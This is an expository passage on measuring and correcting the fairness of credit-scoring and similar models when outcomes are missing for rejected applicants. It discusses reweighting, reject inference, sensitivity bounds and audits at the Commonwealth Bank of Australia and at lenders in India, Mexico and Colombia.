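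Residual unfairness is certain if the old policy picked unusually low-scoring repayers from C and unusually high-scoring ones from D. Kallus and Zhou say that C then received more "benefit of the doubt". They concede that this condition is strong, because a sensible lender prefers high scores in every group. Their weaker condition requires only that u_D be larger than u_C for every pair of cut-offs in some range. Any correction whose two cut-offs fall in that range then leaves D disadvantaged. The same reasoning applies to applicants who would default, so a lender that also tries to equalise its errors on them can still fail.

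They illustrate the weaker condition with 100,000 simulated loan applicants from two equally large groups. One group has more bank accounts on average and fewer missed payments. The old lender approved people at random, with a probability that rose with their chance of repaying, so it approved roughly two-thirds of the better-off group and a third of the other. Outcomes are therefore missing at random (MAR), and the lender can estimate everyone's chance of repaying correctly. Even so, every correction that gives past borrowers in both groups an approval rate between 58% and 95% leaves the worse-off group at a disadvantage among all applicants.

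This seems to conflict with Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal, in which prejudice against a group makes a model's predictions for it more favourable. In both accounts, the disfavoured group's past borrowers are unusually good credit risks. If staff chose them using facts that nobody recorded, the model applies their low default rate to the whole group. If the lender chose them on recorded features, the model's risk estimates can be correct, but past borrowers have higher scores than the group's other repayers. A cut-off that 90% of past borrowers clear then excludes more than 10% of those other repayers.

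The harm can fall on an unexpected group. Kallus and Zhou hid the records of the tenth of credit card holders with the lowest incomes. Fairness corrections based on the remaining records disadvantaged people below the median age, who tend to earn less. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, which is almost unrelated to age, the corrections disadvantaged older people.

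Unequal approval rates alone also don't cause the problem. Kallus and Zhou prove that a correction made on past borrowers carries over to all applicants if and only if approval depended only on group. If the old lender had approved a random 90% of C and 50% of D, its borrowers would have been representative samples of both groups, and the audit would have found the true rates of 84% and 60%. Discrimination based only on group is easier to correct for than a policy under which the lender was suspicious of only some members of a group.

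### Reweighting past borrowers

A lender that has kept its rejected applicants' files can repair the audit if outcomes are MAR. As in reweighting for training, each past borrower counts 1/P(R = 1 | X, G) times. The corrected rate for a group is

weighted number of past repayers the model approves / weighted number of past repayers

In group D, the lender approved 600 of 800 people with strong files, so each of those borrowers counts 1.33 times. It approved 100 of 800 people with thin files, so each of those borrowers counts eight times. The 450 repayers with strong files then represent 600 people and the 50 with thin files represent 400, which gives the true rate of 60%. The same calculation gives 84% for group C.

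The weights can also be used to predict whether an audit will overstate or understate the true rate. Kallus and Zhou prove that the audited rate is too high whenever the repayers the model rejects have a larger average weight than those it approves. In group D, the average weight is 8 for rejected repayers and 1.33 for approved ones. In group C, the averages are 1.78 and 1.04. The audit therefore overstates the rate in both groups, but by much more in D.

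The correction also needs MAR and overlap. Overlap would fail if, for instance, the old policy had refused every thin file in D, because there would be nobody to weight. MAR is harder to check. Suppose the staff chose D's 100 thin-file borrowers partly on facts they did not record, and only 200 of the 800 applicants with thin files would have repaid. The model's true rate for D would then be 600/800, or 75%. If the staff had chosen badly and 600 of the 800 would have repaid, the true rate would be 50%. The lender's records are identical in all these cases, so reweighting gives 60% every time.

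When a lender expands into a new region, its new applicants also differ from its old ones. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for both the missing outcomes and the change in population by combining weights with a model of how large the prediction error is for each kind of person. Their tests use American intensive care records, in which doctors learn some outcomes only for patients whose blood they test. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated outcomes so that the true error was known, their estimator had the least bias at all three. Correcting only for the missing outcomes, or only for the change in patients, could give a misleading estimate. But when an unrecorded variable affected both testing and the outcome, every estimator became more biased as that variable's influence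 grew. They estimate overall error, not a fairness measure, but a lender's audit would face the same obstacle.

### Police stops in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested their argument on New York's Stop, Question, and Frisk police programme. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only the people they stopped, much as loan records cover only borrowers.

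The researchers trained a logistic regression on stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon, to predict whether a search would find nothing. They imagined the police using the model to choose whom to stop, and corrected it in two ways. Both corrections equalise error rates among people whom officers had stopped. The equal opportunity version wrongly targets 11% of innocent people in every racial group. The equalised odds version wrongly targets 14%, and also misses the same share of people carrying weapons in every group. The table gives the estimated rates for the city's population.

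| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% |
| Black | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| Other | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% |

Under the second correction, the model misses 20% of the armed people stopped in every group. Across the city, it misses an estimated 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people, so the remaining errors favour white people in both directions.

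Nobody knows which of the people who were never stopped carried weapons, so these city-wide rates are estimates that depend on the weights. Kallus and Zhou weighted each stop by how common the person's race and police precinct were in the city compared with the stops, and capped the weights at 10. This assumes that everything else on an officer's form, including 30 indicators of reasons for suspicion, is equally common among stopped and never-stopped people of the same race and precinct. It also assumes that officers acted on nothing relevant that they left off the form, whereas Rambachan and Roth's analysis of police searches assumes that officers act on behaviour nobody records. The experiment is good evidence that a correction can fail outside the records used to make it, but the exact percentages are less certain.

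### What different kinds of past decisions leave recoverable

Both the audit and its repair depend on how lenders made the past decisions. Goel and colleagues use causal graphs to work through the possibilities, and include the past decision R as a variable because it determines which records exist. Standard rules for reading these graphs show whether two variables are still related once the analyst knows certain others.

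The first result is that approval rates among past repayers match the true rates among everyone who would repay only if the new model's decision is unrelated to the old one, given group and repayment. But both decisions depend on the applicant's features X. Even among people in group D who would repay, a strong credit file makes both approvals more likely, so the decisions are still related. Collecting more data on approved borrowers does not fix this mismatch.

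The remaining results concern the default rate given X and G:

| Who made the past decisions | How unrecorded facts affect default | Can approved records give the default rate for each X and G? |
|---|---|---|
| An automated rule using X and G | Decisions did not use any | Yes |
| People | Only through X | Yes |
| People | Directly | No |
| People advised by a model | Only through X | Yes |
| People advised by a model | Directly | No |

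If an automated rule decides who is approved, the outcomes are missing at random (MAR) given X and G, even if the rule is discriminatory. A human operator may also use facts that aren't recorded, such as hearing that an applicant has lost a job. If the job loss affects repayment only through the income on the form, the form already accounts for it and the outcomes are still MAR. But if the applicant expects to lose the job next month, the form shows the old income, and refusing the applicant for that reason makes the outcomes missing not at random (MNAR). Giving the operator a model's advice doesn't change this, because the advice is based on recorded features. Most lenders that allow overrides belong in the last two rows of the table.

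The direction of the causal arrows matters too. Goel and colleagues normally assume that features cause the outcome, but sometimes the outcome, or a trait that fixes it, causes the features. For example, a clean payment history may result from the applicant's reliability or from parents who paid the bills. Among applicants with clean histories, those whose parents helped are less likely to be reliable themselves. If an operator knows about the help and takes it into account, the decision is related to reliability even among applicants with the same history. Facts that affect only X, which were harmless in the table, then bias the default rate.

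If the lender keeps no record of rejected applicants, as Goel and colleagues assume, the mix of applicants, P(X, G), is unrecoverable in every row of the table. This matters because a fairness measure needs it. For a model that uses only recorded features,

P(A = 1 | Y = 0, G) = Σ P(A = 1 | X, G) P(Y = 0 | X, G) P(X | G) / Σ P(Y = 0 | X, G) P(X | G)

where both sums run over every kind of file. The repayment rates can come from approved borrowers if outcomes are MAR, but the mix, P(X | G), has to come from everyone who applied. Without it, a lender cannot even check demographic parity. So keeping rejected applicants' files is valuable for fairness checks even when the files add nothing to training. Goel and colleagues also recommend recording more of what people consider when they decide.

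Their own algorithm does not need the old mix. It is meant for organisations that screen applicants in stages, learning more about them at each one. It uses the current applicants and counts someone with a 70% chance of repaying as 0.7 of a repayer. For group D, this would give 600 repayers with strong files and 400 with thin ones, which gives the correct rate. In tests on three datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as one given the full distribution of features. One of the three, the widely used German credit data, describes loans, but only ones that a bank had approved, so the test does not show how the algorithm would treat people the bank rejected.

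### Fairness methods trained on incomplete records

Goel and colleagues tested how much missing records matter in practice by deleting some from two datasets that are standard in fairness research but do not concern loans. Adult holds census records used to predict income, and COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They scored everyone in the training data with a logistic regression and deleted the records of people whose predicted chance of a favourable outcome was below a threshold. They left the test data complete, then ran published fairness methods on the remaining training records.

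The table gives the gap between groups, in percentage points and ignoring its direction, for methods that try to equalise different quantities.

| Quantity to equalise | Adult, remaining records | Adult, complete test data | COMPAS, remaining records | COMPAS, complete test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| False negative rate | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
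| Share predicted favourable | 3.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 26.5 |

In five of the six comparisons, the gap on the complete data is at least ten times as large as on the remaining records. Some of the difference may be overfitting, since any method looks better on the records used to train it. Another comparison avoids this problem by testing on the same people each time. A method that reweights the training data left an equal opportunity gap of 2.9 points on Adult when trained on all the records and 13.3 points when trained after the deletions. On COMPAS, the gap rose from 1.1 to 22.7 points. However, one further method, tested only on Adult, was slightly fairer on the complete data than on the remaining records.

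The deletions were based on a score computed from recorded features, so these outcomes were missing at random (MAR). An approved-only model often predicts default well enough in this situation, but the fairness corrections still failed. The deletions also left nobody below the threshold, so there was no overlap and reweighting could not have repaired the training data.

### Errors in filled-in outcomes

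A lender might instead predict the missing outcomes and measure fairness on everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* works out what happens when the predictions are wrong. For the policy that made the approvals, the measured rate for a group is

true rate × (1 − r × e / f)

where r is the share of the group that the policy rejected, e is the predicted repayment rate among those rejected applicants minus their true rate, and f is the share of the group counted as repayers after the filling-in.

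Equally bad predictions for two groups can therefore distort the comparison between them. The old policy approved 900 of C's 1,000 repayers and 500 of D's. Suppose a model predicts repayment for only half of the rejected repayers in each group. The lender would then calculate that it approved 95% of C's repayers (900/950) and 67% of D's (500/750). This gap is 28 points instead of the true 40, because more of D's repayers were rejected and so the model misses more of them.

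A lender that adjusts its policy until the measured gap is small may simply be exploiting these errors. To guarantee a true accuracy gap of at most ten points, the paper requires the measured gap and the distortion to be at most five points each. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. A lender cannot check the distortion directly, so the paper estimates it by reweighting earlier approvals. This again assumes that approval depended only on recorded features and group.

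### How far a fairness measure can move

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculate how wrong a fairness measure could be if some people were missing from the data. They assume that an auditor has only each person's group, outcome and model prediction. Their method searches all the populations that could have produced those records, with up to a chosen share of people missing, to find the largest gap between groups. By their count, 85% of the benchmark datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods have this kind of selection.

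A few missing people can change a fairness rate substantially when the rate is based on a small number of cases. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes a small group with 50 repayers, all of whom the model approves. If another 50 people, about 5% of the total, are missing, and all of them are repayers from that group whom the model would reject, the true approval rate among the group's repayers is 50%, not 100%.

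Averaged over 14 datasets and three kinds of model, demographic parity was the most robust fairness measure. Predictive parity, which requires the people a model approves to repay at the same rate in every group, was the most fragile. Measures closely related to equal opportunity, which compare error rates among people with the same outcome, came in between. In a test on the Adult dataset, Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of people to be missing and up to 5% of outcomes to be inaccurate, and the worst-case gap in equalised odds reached its largest possible value. More knowledge would narrow these worst cases, but 5% is very little in lending, where Lending Club, for example, had no outcomes for 86% of its 2012 applicants.

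A lender that has its rejected applicants' files can check more, because it knows their groups and what the model would decide. In the example, the model approves 78% of C's applicants and 50% of D's, so the lender can measure demographic parity exactly. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, and the lender can calculate only bounds on these. D's rate is lowest, at 38%, if all 200 unfinanced applicants with strong files would default and all 700 with thin files would repay. It is highest, at 93%, if the reverse is true. C's rate is between 78% and 90%, so the model could favour D by up to 15 points or C by up to 53. Researchers have used further assumptions to narrow such bounds for applicants to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

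Other parts of a lender's business can also distort the comparison. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval model passes a fairness test while a separate model sets interest rates. If the second model charges one group more, more of that group will default, and the records will seem to justify approving fewer of them. A lender can also appear to treat its applicants fairly because its reputation keeps some people from applying.

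### Looking for a better rule despite missing outcomes

A regulator may only need to know whether a fairer rule exists that is just as accurate. American employment law, for example, forbids a selection procedure that disadvantages a group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues frame this question using three measures: accuracy for one group, accuracy for the other, and fairness. They define a frontier as the set of rules that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The question is then whether the lender's rule lies on the frontier or behind it, but missing outcomes make the frontier itself uncertain.

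Their method, introduced earlier, looks for a rule that is better than the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. It fills in those outcomes in the way that most favours the current rule, counting everyone that rule would approve as a repayer and everyone it would reject as a defaulter. A rule that still does better would do so however the missing outcomes were filled in.

Suppose the current rule rejects 100 people with a certain kind of file. The lender has outcomes for 60 of them from an earlier policy, and 55 repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, the rule is wrong about 55 people and right about 45, so approving all 100 would cause fewer mistakes. The lender could not have shown this with outcomes for fewer than half of the 100, because it would have had to count more than half as defaulters. It has outcomes for only an eighth of D's applicants with thin files,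 where a fairer rule would have to start.

The method treats a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally serious mistakes, which few lenders would accept. It also requires both defaults and repayments among the observed outcomes for every kind of file, so it can't be used when a lender applies a strict cut-off. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

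### Judges assigned almost at random

Bail researchers also learn from differences between decision-makers. New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, so each judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. The lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, so researchers can see how those people behave, as with the lenient branch in the earlier example of two bank branches.

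In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) compared white and Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct, which is close to the equal opportunity criterion. They found that an algorithm recommended release eight percentage points more often for the white defendants, a gap that made up 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) traced such gaps to the algorithm's inputs, which can differ by race even among people who would behave identically. Measuring and removing these differences stopped the algorithms from discriminating. It also made their predictions more accurate, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes.

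A lender could do the same by assigning applications to loan officers at random and recording who decided each one. As with the two branches, the officers would have to differ in how readily they approve applicants but not affect repayment in other ways, such as by offering different terms. An automated lender has no loan officers, so it would need to approve some applicants at random, as Monedo did.

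## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: fairness estimates that count rejected applicants

Few lenders approve applicants at random, but many keep records of the applicants they reject. Researchers have used such records from Commonwealth Bank of Australia to compare how credit models treat different groups when rejected applicants are included. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) looked for a model that narrows the gap between groups without predicting worse, assuming that outcomes are missing at random (MAR). In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) relaxed that assumption and calculated how much the results could change.

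### Who applied and who got a loan

Coston and colleagues used 7,414 personal loan applications made by people new to the bank between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, meaning it approved them and the applicants took the loans. Within five months, 2.0% of the funded loans had defaulted, which is only about 67 loans. Borrowers who stopped paying in month six count as good borrowers.

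To compare groups, the researchers sorted applicants by where they lived. The Australian Bureau of Statistics rates regions with an index that combines 16 census measures, such as the share of households with no internet connection, and the researchers classed the most disadvantaged quarter of regions as disadvantaged. Applicants from these regions made 21.7% of the applications and received 19.7% of the funded loans. The bank funded about 41% of their applications and about 46% of everyone else's. Some of this gap may come from applicants who turned down the bank's offers.

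### Searching among models that predict about equally well

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still score particular people very differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose a model that relies on income predicts an average default risk of 6% in disadvantaged regions and 4% elsewhere, while a model that relies on past payments predicts 5% and 4.3%. If their errors are almost the same, a lender that looks only at error could choose either.

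Coston and colleagues search for the model with the smaller gap:

minimise | average predicted risk in disadvantaged regions − average predicted risk elsewhere |

subject to: error ≤ (1 + δ) × error of the existing model

With δ set to 1%, the new model may be at most 1% less accurate than the old one. In most fairness methods, the lender instead chooses an acceptable gap between groups and then minimises error. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender finds it easier to decide how much accuracy it can accept losing. An auditor can also run the search with only the existing model's average error, without its individual predictions.

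In each round, the algorithm finds the model with the lowest combination of gap and weighted error. It then raises the weight on error if that model exceeds the error limit, or lowers the weight if its error is below the limit. After up to 500 rounds, the result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, which a final step reduces to at most two. If two remain, applicants with identical files can get different scores, depending on which model the lender draws for each applicant.

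Coston and colleagues also used the search to audit COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict reoffending. Its average prediction was 0.19 higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Among simple models with an error within 1% of COMPAS's, this gap ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, so a model could have a smaller gap and be nearly as accurate. The audit did not correct for missing outcomes, because the records leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

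### Filling in outcomes for rejected applicants or for everyone

The search needs an error for every applicant, including those the bank did not fund. Coston and colleagues assume MAR and overlap, and train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on funded borrowers to estimate each person's default risk from the recorded features. They then use the estimates in one of two ways:

- "Reject inference by extrapolation" keeps the real outcomes of funded borrowers and uses the forest's estimates for everyone else.
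- "Interpolation and extrapolation" uses the forest's estimates for everyone, including borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows.

Throwing away real outcomes looks wasteful, but it can make sense because of how squared error works. If a person's true risk is μ and a model predicts f, the average squared error is

(μ − f)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term is chance, which no model can predict. If the forest's estimates were exactly right, using them for everyone, including funded borrowers, would remove this noise without changing which model is best. But it would also discard funded borrowers' recorded outcomes, which the lender needs to correct the forest where it is wrong about them.

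The choice also changes how much worse the model's predictions can get under a 1% tolerance. Suppose everyone's true risk is 20%, so the chance term is 0.16, and the existing model's own mistakes add 0.01. A tolerance of 1% of the total allows those mistakes to grow by 0.0017, or 17%. Without the chance term, they can grow by only 1%. The search therefore has much less room to narrow the gap when every outcome is an estimate.

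Keeping the real outcomes and estimating the missing ones is a form of fuzzy augmentation, which has no effect when a logistic regression learns from its own predictions. Here a linear model learns from a forest's estimates, so the final model can differ from one trained only on approved applicants.

### What the test on the bank's applications found

Because the repayment outcomes of unfunded applicants are unknown, Coston and colleagues simulated outcomes for all applicants. Using a larger sample of the bank's applications, they trained one forest to predict funding and another to predict default among funded borrowers. They then used the predicted probabilities to randomly draw a funding decision and a repayment outcome for each applicant. They trained the credit models on 4,906 applicants, using only the simulated outcomes of those funded in the draw, and tested them on the other 2,508.

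On a test set of all applicants, searching for a fairer model with filled-in outcomes narrowed the gap in average predicted risk and barely changed the AUC. The resulting models had a higher AUC than every approved-only model, and only one approved-only model had a smaller gap. Even before the search, filling in outcomes gave a smaller gap and a lower squared error than training on funded loans alone.

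Testing only on funded applicants understated the gap for all the methods, and it overstated the AUC of the approved-only models and of a method that reweights borrowers. Like demographic parity, a gap in average predicted risk does not depend on who repaid, so the gap was understated because the test left out the rejected applicants' files, not because their outcomes were missing.

When the search for a fairer model used only funded loans, the resulting model had a larger gap among all test applicants than the ordinary approved-only model did. Coston and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the gap did shrink among the funded applicants used for training. But that result doesn't distinguish overfitting from the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe.

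The test favours filled-in outcomes in several ways. The invented outcomes depend only on recorded features, so they are MAR, and the test can't show what would happen if outcomes were missing not at random (MNAR). The forest that fills in outcomes also has the same settings as the forest that invented them, which no real lender could count on.

The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. To train the random forest that generated the outcomes, the researchers sampled repaid loans at a hundredth of the rate of defaulted ones, so about two-thirds of the loans used to train each tree were defaults. Unless they scaled the predicted probabilities back down, the generated outcomes had a default rate far above the real 2%.

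### Limits on how far rejected and funded applicants may differ

Rambachan and colleagues used data on 372,346 applications to the bank, which funded about a third of them. The earlier study used a random 2% sample of more than 360,000 applications, and the bank had funded 44.9% of the 7,414 in that sample. Chance can't explain such a large difference in a sample of that size, so the two studies probably selected or counted applications differently.

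They define δ(X) as the default rate that unfunded applicants with features X would have had, minus the rate among funded borrowers with the same features. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) + P(R = 0 | X) × δ(X)

The lender can estimate everything on the right-hand side except δ(X). Setting δ(X) to zero gives MAR, and allowing every possible value gives Manski's bounds. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst set a lower and an upper limit on δ(X) between these extremes, and describe three ways to choose the limits.

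The simplest assumption is a limit on the ratio of the unfunded applicants' default rate to the funded applicants' rate. Parcelling uses a single value for this ratio, whereas here the analyst gives a range. Suppose all the bank's applicants had the same features. With a third funded and 2% of those in default, Manski's bounds for the overall default rate run from 0.7% to 67%. If unfunded applicants are at least as likely to default as funded ones but at most twice as likely, the range shrinks to between 2% and 3.3%. This narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. In group A of the invented example, the ratio was about 3.9, so a limit of 2 would give a range of 11.1% to 14.2% and miss the true rate of 20%.

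The analyst can also use repayment on other loans. *How Costly is Noise?* estimates rejected applicants' risk this way, using credit reports on which more than 90% of applicants had at least one loan. This assumes that outcomes on the requested loan and on other loans agree equally often for funded and unfunded applicants with the same features. Suppose they agree for 92% of funded borrowers, and 6% of the unfunded applicants defaulted on another loan. The outcomes then differ for 8% of the unfunded applicants, so between 2% and 14% of them would have defaulted on the requested loan. The rate is 2% if none of the 6% would have defaulted on it, because they make up 6 of the 8 percentage points and only the remaining 2% would have defaulted. The rate is 14% if all of the 6% would have defaulted on it, because the 8% are then additional defaulters.

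Differences between decision-makers can also put limits on the true default rate. In the earlier example of two bank branches, the lenient branch approved 90% of applicants, of whom 16.5% defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would therefore be at least 14.9%, if no rejected applicant would have defaulted, and at most 24.9%, if all of them would have. The strict branch's records give a much wider range, from 4.4% to 54.4%. Since both branches draw on the same kind of applicant, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 14.9% to 24.9%. A selection model gives exactly 20% from the same figures, but only by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

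### From a range of risks to a range of fairness measures

A range of default rates implies a range for any measure of a model's performance. For a predicted risk s, the squared error is

(s − Y)² = s² + (1 − 2s) × Y

because Y is either 0 or 1. A higher default rate among unfunded applicants therefore increases the error for people with a predicted risk below 50% and reduces it for people above 50%. To find the worst possible Brier score, the analyst uses the highest allowed default rate for everyone below 50% and the lowest for everyone above.

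Equal opportunity is harder to bound because the missing outcomes affect both the number of repayers the model approves and the total number of repayers. Rambachan and colleagues use linear programming to find its highest and lowest possible values. In the earlier fairness audit of groups C and D, the model approved everyone with a strong file and nobody with a thin one. Suppose unfunded applicants are between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to default as funded borrowers in the same group with the same kind of file. The model's approval rate among D's repayers is then highest if unfunded people with strong files default at the same rate as their funded counterparts and those with thin files default at 1.5 times the rate of theirs.

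| Share of repayers approved | No assumption | Ratio from 1 to 1.5 | Ratio of 1 (MAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 78% to 90% | 84% to 87% | 84% |
| Group D | 38% to 93% | 59% to 73% | 60% |

With the ratio limited to 1.5, the model favours C by between 11 and 28 points. The gap could disappear only if the limit rose to about 1.8. Rambachan and colleagues call this value the "breakdown" level, and an analyst can then judge whether a ratio that high is plausible.

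The ranges also depend on estimates of each applicant's default risk and chance of funding, which contain errors. The researchers estimate both on one part of the data and correct them on another, using funded borrowers weighted by the inverse of their chance of funding. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants and 500 features, the error in the estimated upper limit was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal method that used the true values, compared with 18.4% larger without the correction. Like other reweighting, the correction requires overlap.

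### Credit scores that allow for hidden differences

Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious credit score from the upper end of each applicant's range. If unfunded applicants can be at most twice as risky as funded ones, the cautious risk is

estimated risk × (1 + chance of not being funded)

If two applicants each have an estimated risk of 3%, and the bank funds 90% of people like the first and 20% of people like the second, their cautious risks are 3.3% and 5.4%.

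If the bank funded the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants. About 15% of the people funded under the ordinary score would lose their loans to other applicants. Some of these changes may come from refitting the model rather than from the caution itself. The weights on some features, such as occupation, also changed considerably.

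This kind of caution can penalise people because a lender was reluctant to lend to their group in the past. In the version of the invented example where staff disliked lending to group B, they approved 72% of group A and 34% of group B. The cautious score would raise A's estimated risk by 28% and B's by 66%, whether or not the staff had good reasons for their decisions.

Rambachan and colleagues also work out the decision rule that does best in the worst case. The rule depends on both ends of the range if refusing a good borrower counts as a loss, and on the upper end alone only if the lender gives no weight to what happens with the people it refuses.

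### Accuracy for higher and lower incomes

The researchers also tested an ordinary score trained on funded loans and compared applications above and below the median income. They assumed throughout that unfunded applicants are at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features.

| Highest allowed ratio | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (MAR) | Brier score, everyone | 0.143 |
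| 2 | Brier score, everyone | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| 1 (MAR) | AUC, everyone | 0.637 |
| 1.5 | AUC, everyone | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| 1 (MAR) | Brier score, lower and higher income | 0.169 and 0.136 |
| 1 (MAR) | AUC, lower and higher income | 0.616 and 0.603 |
| 1.25 | AUC, lower income | 0.581 to 0.654 |
| 1.25 | AUC, higher income | 0.567 to 0.653 |

Assuming outcomes were missing at random (MAR), the Brier score was 24% worse for lower-income applicants. The two groups could have equal errors only if the limit on the ratio were at least 1.69. For comparison, the applicants Monedo rejected were probably about twice as likely to be bad as those it approved, but that ratio includes differences that recorded features would explain.

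The Brier scores are puzzlingly high. Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, so a model that gave every borrower a 2% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.02, one-seventh of 0.143. The score's typical prediction for people who repaid must have been above 35%, unless the researchers changed the mix of loans before testing. One possible cause is that they trained the score on a sample with most of the repaid loans removed, as in the earlier study. The income gap in the Brier score may then mostly reflect how inflated the predictions were for each group. Inflated predictions do not affect how the score ranks borrowers, and the AUC was practically the same for both income groups. The figure of 1.69 measures how well the error gap withstands missing outcomes, but a lender might be able to remove the gap by recalibrating the score.

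The assumption that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones is also doubtful at this bank. Rambachan and colleagues point out that some applicants may have turned down its offer and taken another lender's, and these may be the safer ones. The analyst could allow for this by setting the lowest ratio below 1, which would widen all the ranges.

### Whether reject inference narrows or widens group gaps

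Kumar and colleagues cite work suggesting that some reject inference methods are fairer than others. The original version of the invented example shows how the methods can differ. The groups are equally risky, but the lender did not lend to 280 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 500 of group B's. The table gives the default rate that a lender would calculate for each group.

| Treatment of applicants without loans | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
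|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, or given the risk of approved borrowers | 11.1% | 20% | 8.9 |
| All counted as repayers | 8% | 10% | 2 |
| Twice as risky as approved borrowers | 14.2% | 30% | 15.8 |
| All counted as defaulters | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| True outcomes | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Assumptions about rejected applicants have more effect on the estimate for a group with more of them. Assuming that rejected applicants are riskier than approved borrowers therefore widens the gap between the groups here, and assuming that they are safer narrows it. A narrower gap is not evidence that a method works. Counting every rejected applicant as a repayer produces the smallest error in the gap, but it understates both groups' default rates by half or more.

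The Commonwealth Bank test gives the clearest result so far. Reject inference narrowed the gap between regions, but the test used invented outcomes that satisfied the method's own assumption.

*Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?*, presented in Edinburgh in 2025, examines this question with Lending Club data. According to its abstract, reject inference might amplify an unfair bias if protected groups are overrepresented among rejected applicants. The researchers planned to compare several standard methods, including parcelling and fuzzy augmentation, with using no reject inference, and to propose fairer versions. They also planned a follow-up on a lender's own data, with a true sensitive attribute and outcomes that are MNAR. The abstract gives no results, but one is predictable because fuzzy augmentation can't affect the fairness of a logistic regression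 that keeps the same features. The fairness of the other methods will be hard to judge on Lending Club data, where the outcomes of rejected applicants are themselves inferred.

### Audits by gender in India, Mexico and Colombia

Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works with lenders in 34 countries, has used reject inference to look for bias against women. For *Check Your Bias* (2022), it and the University of Zurich audited three lenders.

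Lendingkart, an Indian lender to small businesses, makes its decisions almost entirely by algorithm. It approved women slightly less often than men, but the gap disappeared when the auditors excluded rejections under fixed policy rules. One rule concerns business ownership, which Lendingkart checks by phone. More women than men falsely claimed ownership, for instance when applying on behalf of a male relative. Rejected men and women had similar credit scores.

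At a large Mexican bank, which the guide calls Banco Anonimo, an algorithm sorts applicants by risk and loan officers decide on the less certain ones. The bank approved women about 1.5 percentage points more often than similar men, but the auditors concluded that rejected women were significantly more likely than rejected men to have been good borrowers. They reached the same conclusion about Aflore, a Colombian lender that finds customers through informal local advisers. Aflore approved women 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more often than men.

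The auditors used two methods to decide which rejected applicants would have repaid. Reclassification with a stricter cut-off counts a rejected applicant as wrongly rejected if their predicted default risk is below 10%. The other method matches rejected applicants with approved borrowers who have similar features, and counts them as wrongly rejected if fewer than half of those borrowers defaulted. These rules can give opposite answers. In group A of the invented example, 11.1% of approved borrowers defaulted, so the lender would be right to reject all 280 applicants under the first rule and wrong to reject any of them under the second. The guide does not report the share of women wrongly rejected at the three lenders, and the tables that appear to do so contain made-up numbers to show the format.

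Other evidence from the Mexican bank is also ambiguous. Rejected women had an average credit score of 545, compared with 539 for rejected men. But approved women also had higher scores than approved men, 561 compared with 554. If women who apply tend to have higher scores, both differences could arise even if the bank treated men and women with the same score alike.

The difference between rejected men and women was largest among applicants whom the bank had visited at home. The auditors interpreted this as a sign of unconscious bias. They may be right, but the audit can't distinguish bias from officers learning about real repayment problems during the visits. Officers make these visits to learn about income and coming expenses, and both of the auditors' methods assume that officers learned nothing about repayment beyond the recorded features. If the visits revealed real problems that are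 missing from the files, some of the women who appear to have been wrongly rejected would have defaulted.

The auditors proposed an experiment in which Banco Anonimo would approve a random selection of applicants whom it had narrowly rejected but who seemed likely to repay. They also proposed showing some loan officers the algorithm's scores, to see whether this reduced subjective judgements. The bank dropped both plans because of other priorities. For Aflore, the team developed an algorithm to find rejected applicants who seemed likely to repay and proposed offering loans to some of them, but the guide reports no outcome.

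*Making Data Work for Women*, an account on the website of the project's funder, data.org, reports that in all three countries a substantial number of rejected women should have received loans. This fits the guide's conclusion that each lender had rejected some people who would probably have repaid. It is not evidence of bias against women in all three countries, because the auditors found no difference between rejected men and women at Lendingkart.

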